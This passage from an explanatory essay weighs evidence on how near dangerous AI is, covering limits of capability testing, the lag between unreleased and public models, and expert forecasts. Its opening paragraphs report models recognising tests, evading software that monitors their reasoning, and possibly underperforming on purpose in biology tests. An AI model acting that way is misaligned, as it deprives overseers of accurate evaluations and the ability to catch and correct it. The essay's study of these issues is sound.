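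*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests than it had with GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading software that monitors its written reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the same problem among the limits of the company's assessment, along with the possibility that its models have hidden abilities and that dangerous abilities could change suddenly as models get larger.

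Testers can also fail to draw out an ability that a model has. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its measured efficiency rose by 38%, though the range of uncertainty included no gain. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of their eight tasks, so they had no result for it on that task. SecureBio partly avoided this problem by testing a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards. That wouldn't help if a model deliberately did badly, which Mowshowitz worried about when some of Astra's biology scores slipped.

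A pass is usually stronger evidence than a failure, because a model that fails to break into a realistic network might have succeeded with better tools, more time or a different instruction. In the power grid example, a failure should therefore lower the estimate less than it does in the calculation.

A pass can also be misleading if the test is much easier than the real task. The experiments in TasteVal ran on one chip, while leading laboratories use many thousands. A simulated network may have no defenders who notice an attack and respond. The more of the real task's difficulties a test includes, the fewer models will pass it without being dangerous in practice.

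### Why public products lag behind

Even a perfect test of the models on sale would miss the most capable ones, because developers test a model and build safeguards before they release it. The delay is sometimes short. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out Critical abilities in its upcoming Astra model, based on tests from the previous few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the news on 10 August, and the model went on sale on 3 September. During those weeks, people could learn this from the announcement but not by using a chatbot.

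In a more serious case, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps information such as passwords and bank payments secret. The weaknesses were in the mathematics itself, and human experts had missed them.

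The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. The newer standards that the US government has approved to withstand quantum computers use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. But because of the findings, Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. They told the government first and are not publishing their methods.

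They are also withholding exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders know that the public was behind, but not whether by weeks or by many months. Anyone who judged AI's cryptographic ability on 4 December by trying the available products would have underestimated it, and could not have known by how much.

Two laboratories found weaknesses independently, which makes a lucky accident less likely and suggests that others could do the same. The joint statement points out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. These findings are far stronger evidence of a dangerous ability than the discovery of any number of copper deposits. Still, using a mathematical weakness to cause a disaster would take more than finding it, and because the methods are secret, outsiders cannot judge how much more.

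### What forecasters expect

People who forecast when advanced AI will arrive have to combine evidence of this kind with their own judgement, and their answers depend heavily on what they are asked. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One group was asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another was asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, and gave a 50% chance by 2116. The survey of 352 researchers that Yudkowsky cited had found a similar gap.

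Questions about danger had the same problem. The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5%. Different researchers were asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because it covers only one way the outcome could happen, but mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

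In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave a panel of experts three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the fastest, AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. In the slowest, it is a useful assistant. The institute asked the experts what share of the panel would eventually pick each description as the closest to reality, and the average answers were 23% for the fastest and 28% for the slowest. These are forecasts of the panel's opinions, so the first figure does not mean a 23% chance of very rapid progress. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would pick the fastest description, and that they would be wrong, could have given the same answer.

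The panel also answered before the mathematical results of 2026. A more recent forecast shows how much new measurements can move such dates. The AI Futures Model, which calculates how AI research might speed up, had a median date of mid-2030 for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own growth rate into the model, the date moved to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that progress on eight small tasks carries over to research at the largest laboratories.

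Expert opinion is therefore some evidence that dangerous AI could be only years away, but it is a poor guide to how many years. If a change of wording can move the median date by 69 years, the disagreement between 2028 and 2030 deserves little attention.

### Four observations side by side

The table compares an ore discovery with three other observations that someone might take as signs that dangerous AI is close. Each weight applies to someone who doesn't already know about the other three.

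| Observation | Meaning of "close" it informs | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specialised system helps to find an ore deposit | Hardly any; at most time, through cheaper copper for data centres | Slight | Such finds are about as likely whether dangerous AI is near or decades away |
| A specialised model works in new domains without retraining | Remaining research | Moderate | It would show progress on transfer, which today's specialised systems mostly lack, but not an ability to cause harm |
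| The best score on a general index rises faster than its trend | Time | Moderate | General-purpose models' abilities tend to rise together, but the index contains few tests of dangerous ones and can hide a sudden jump |
| A model passes a realistic test of a dangerous capability | Gap on a test | Strong, for that danger only | A model that lacks the ability would rarely pass, although a failure is weaker evidence because testers may not have drawn the ability out |
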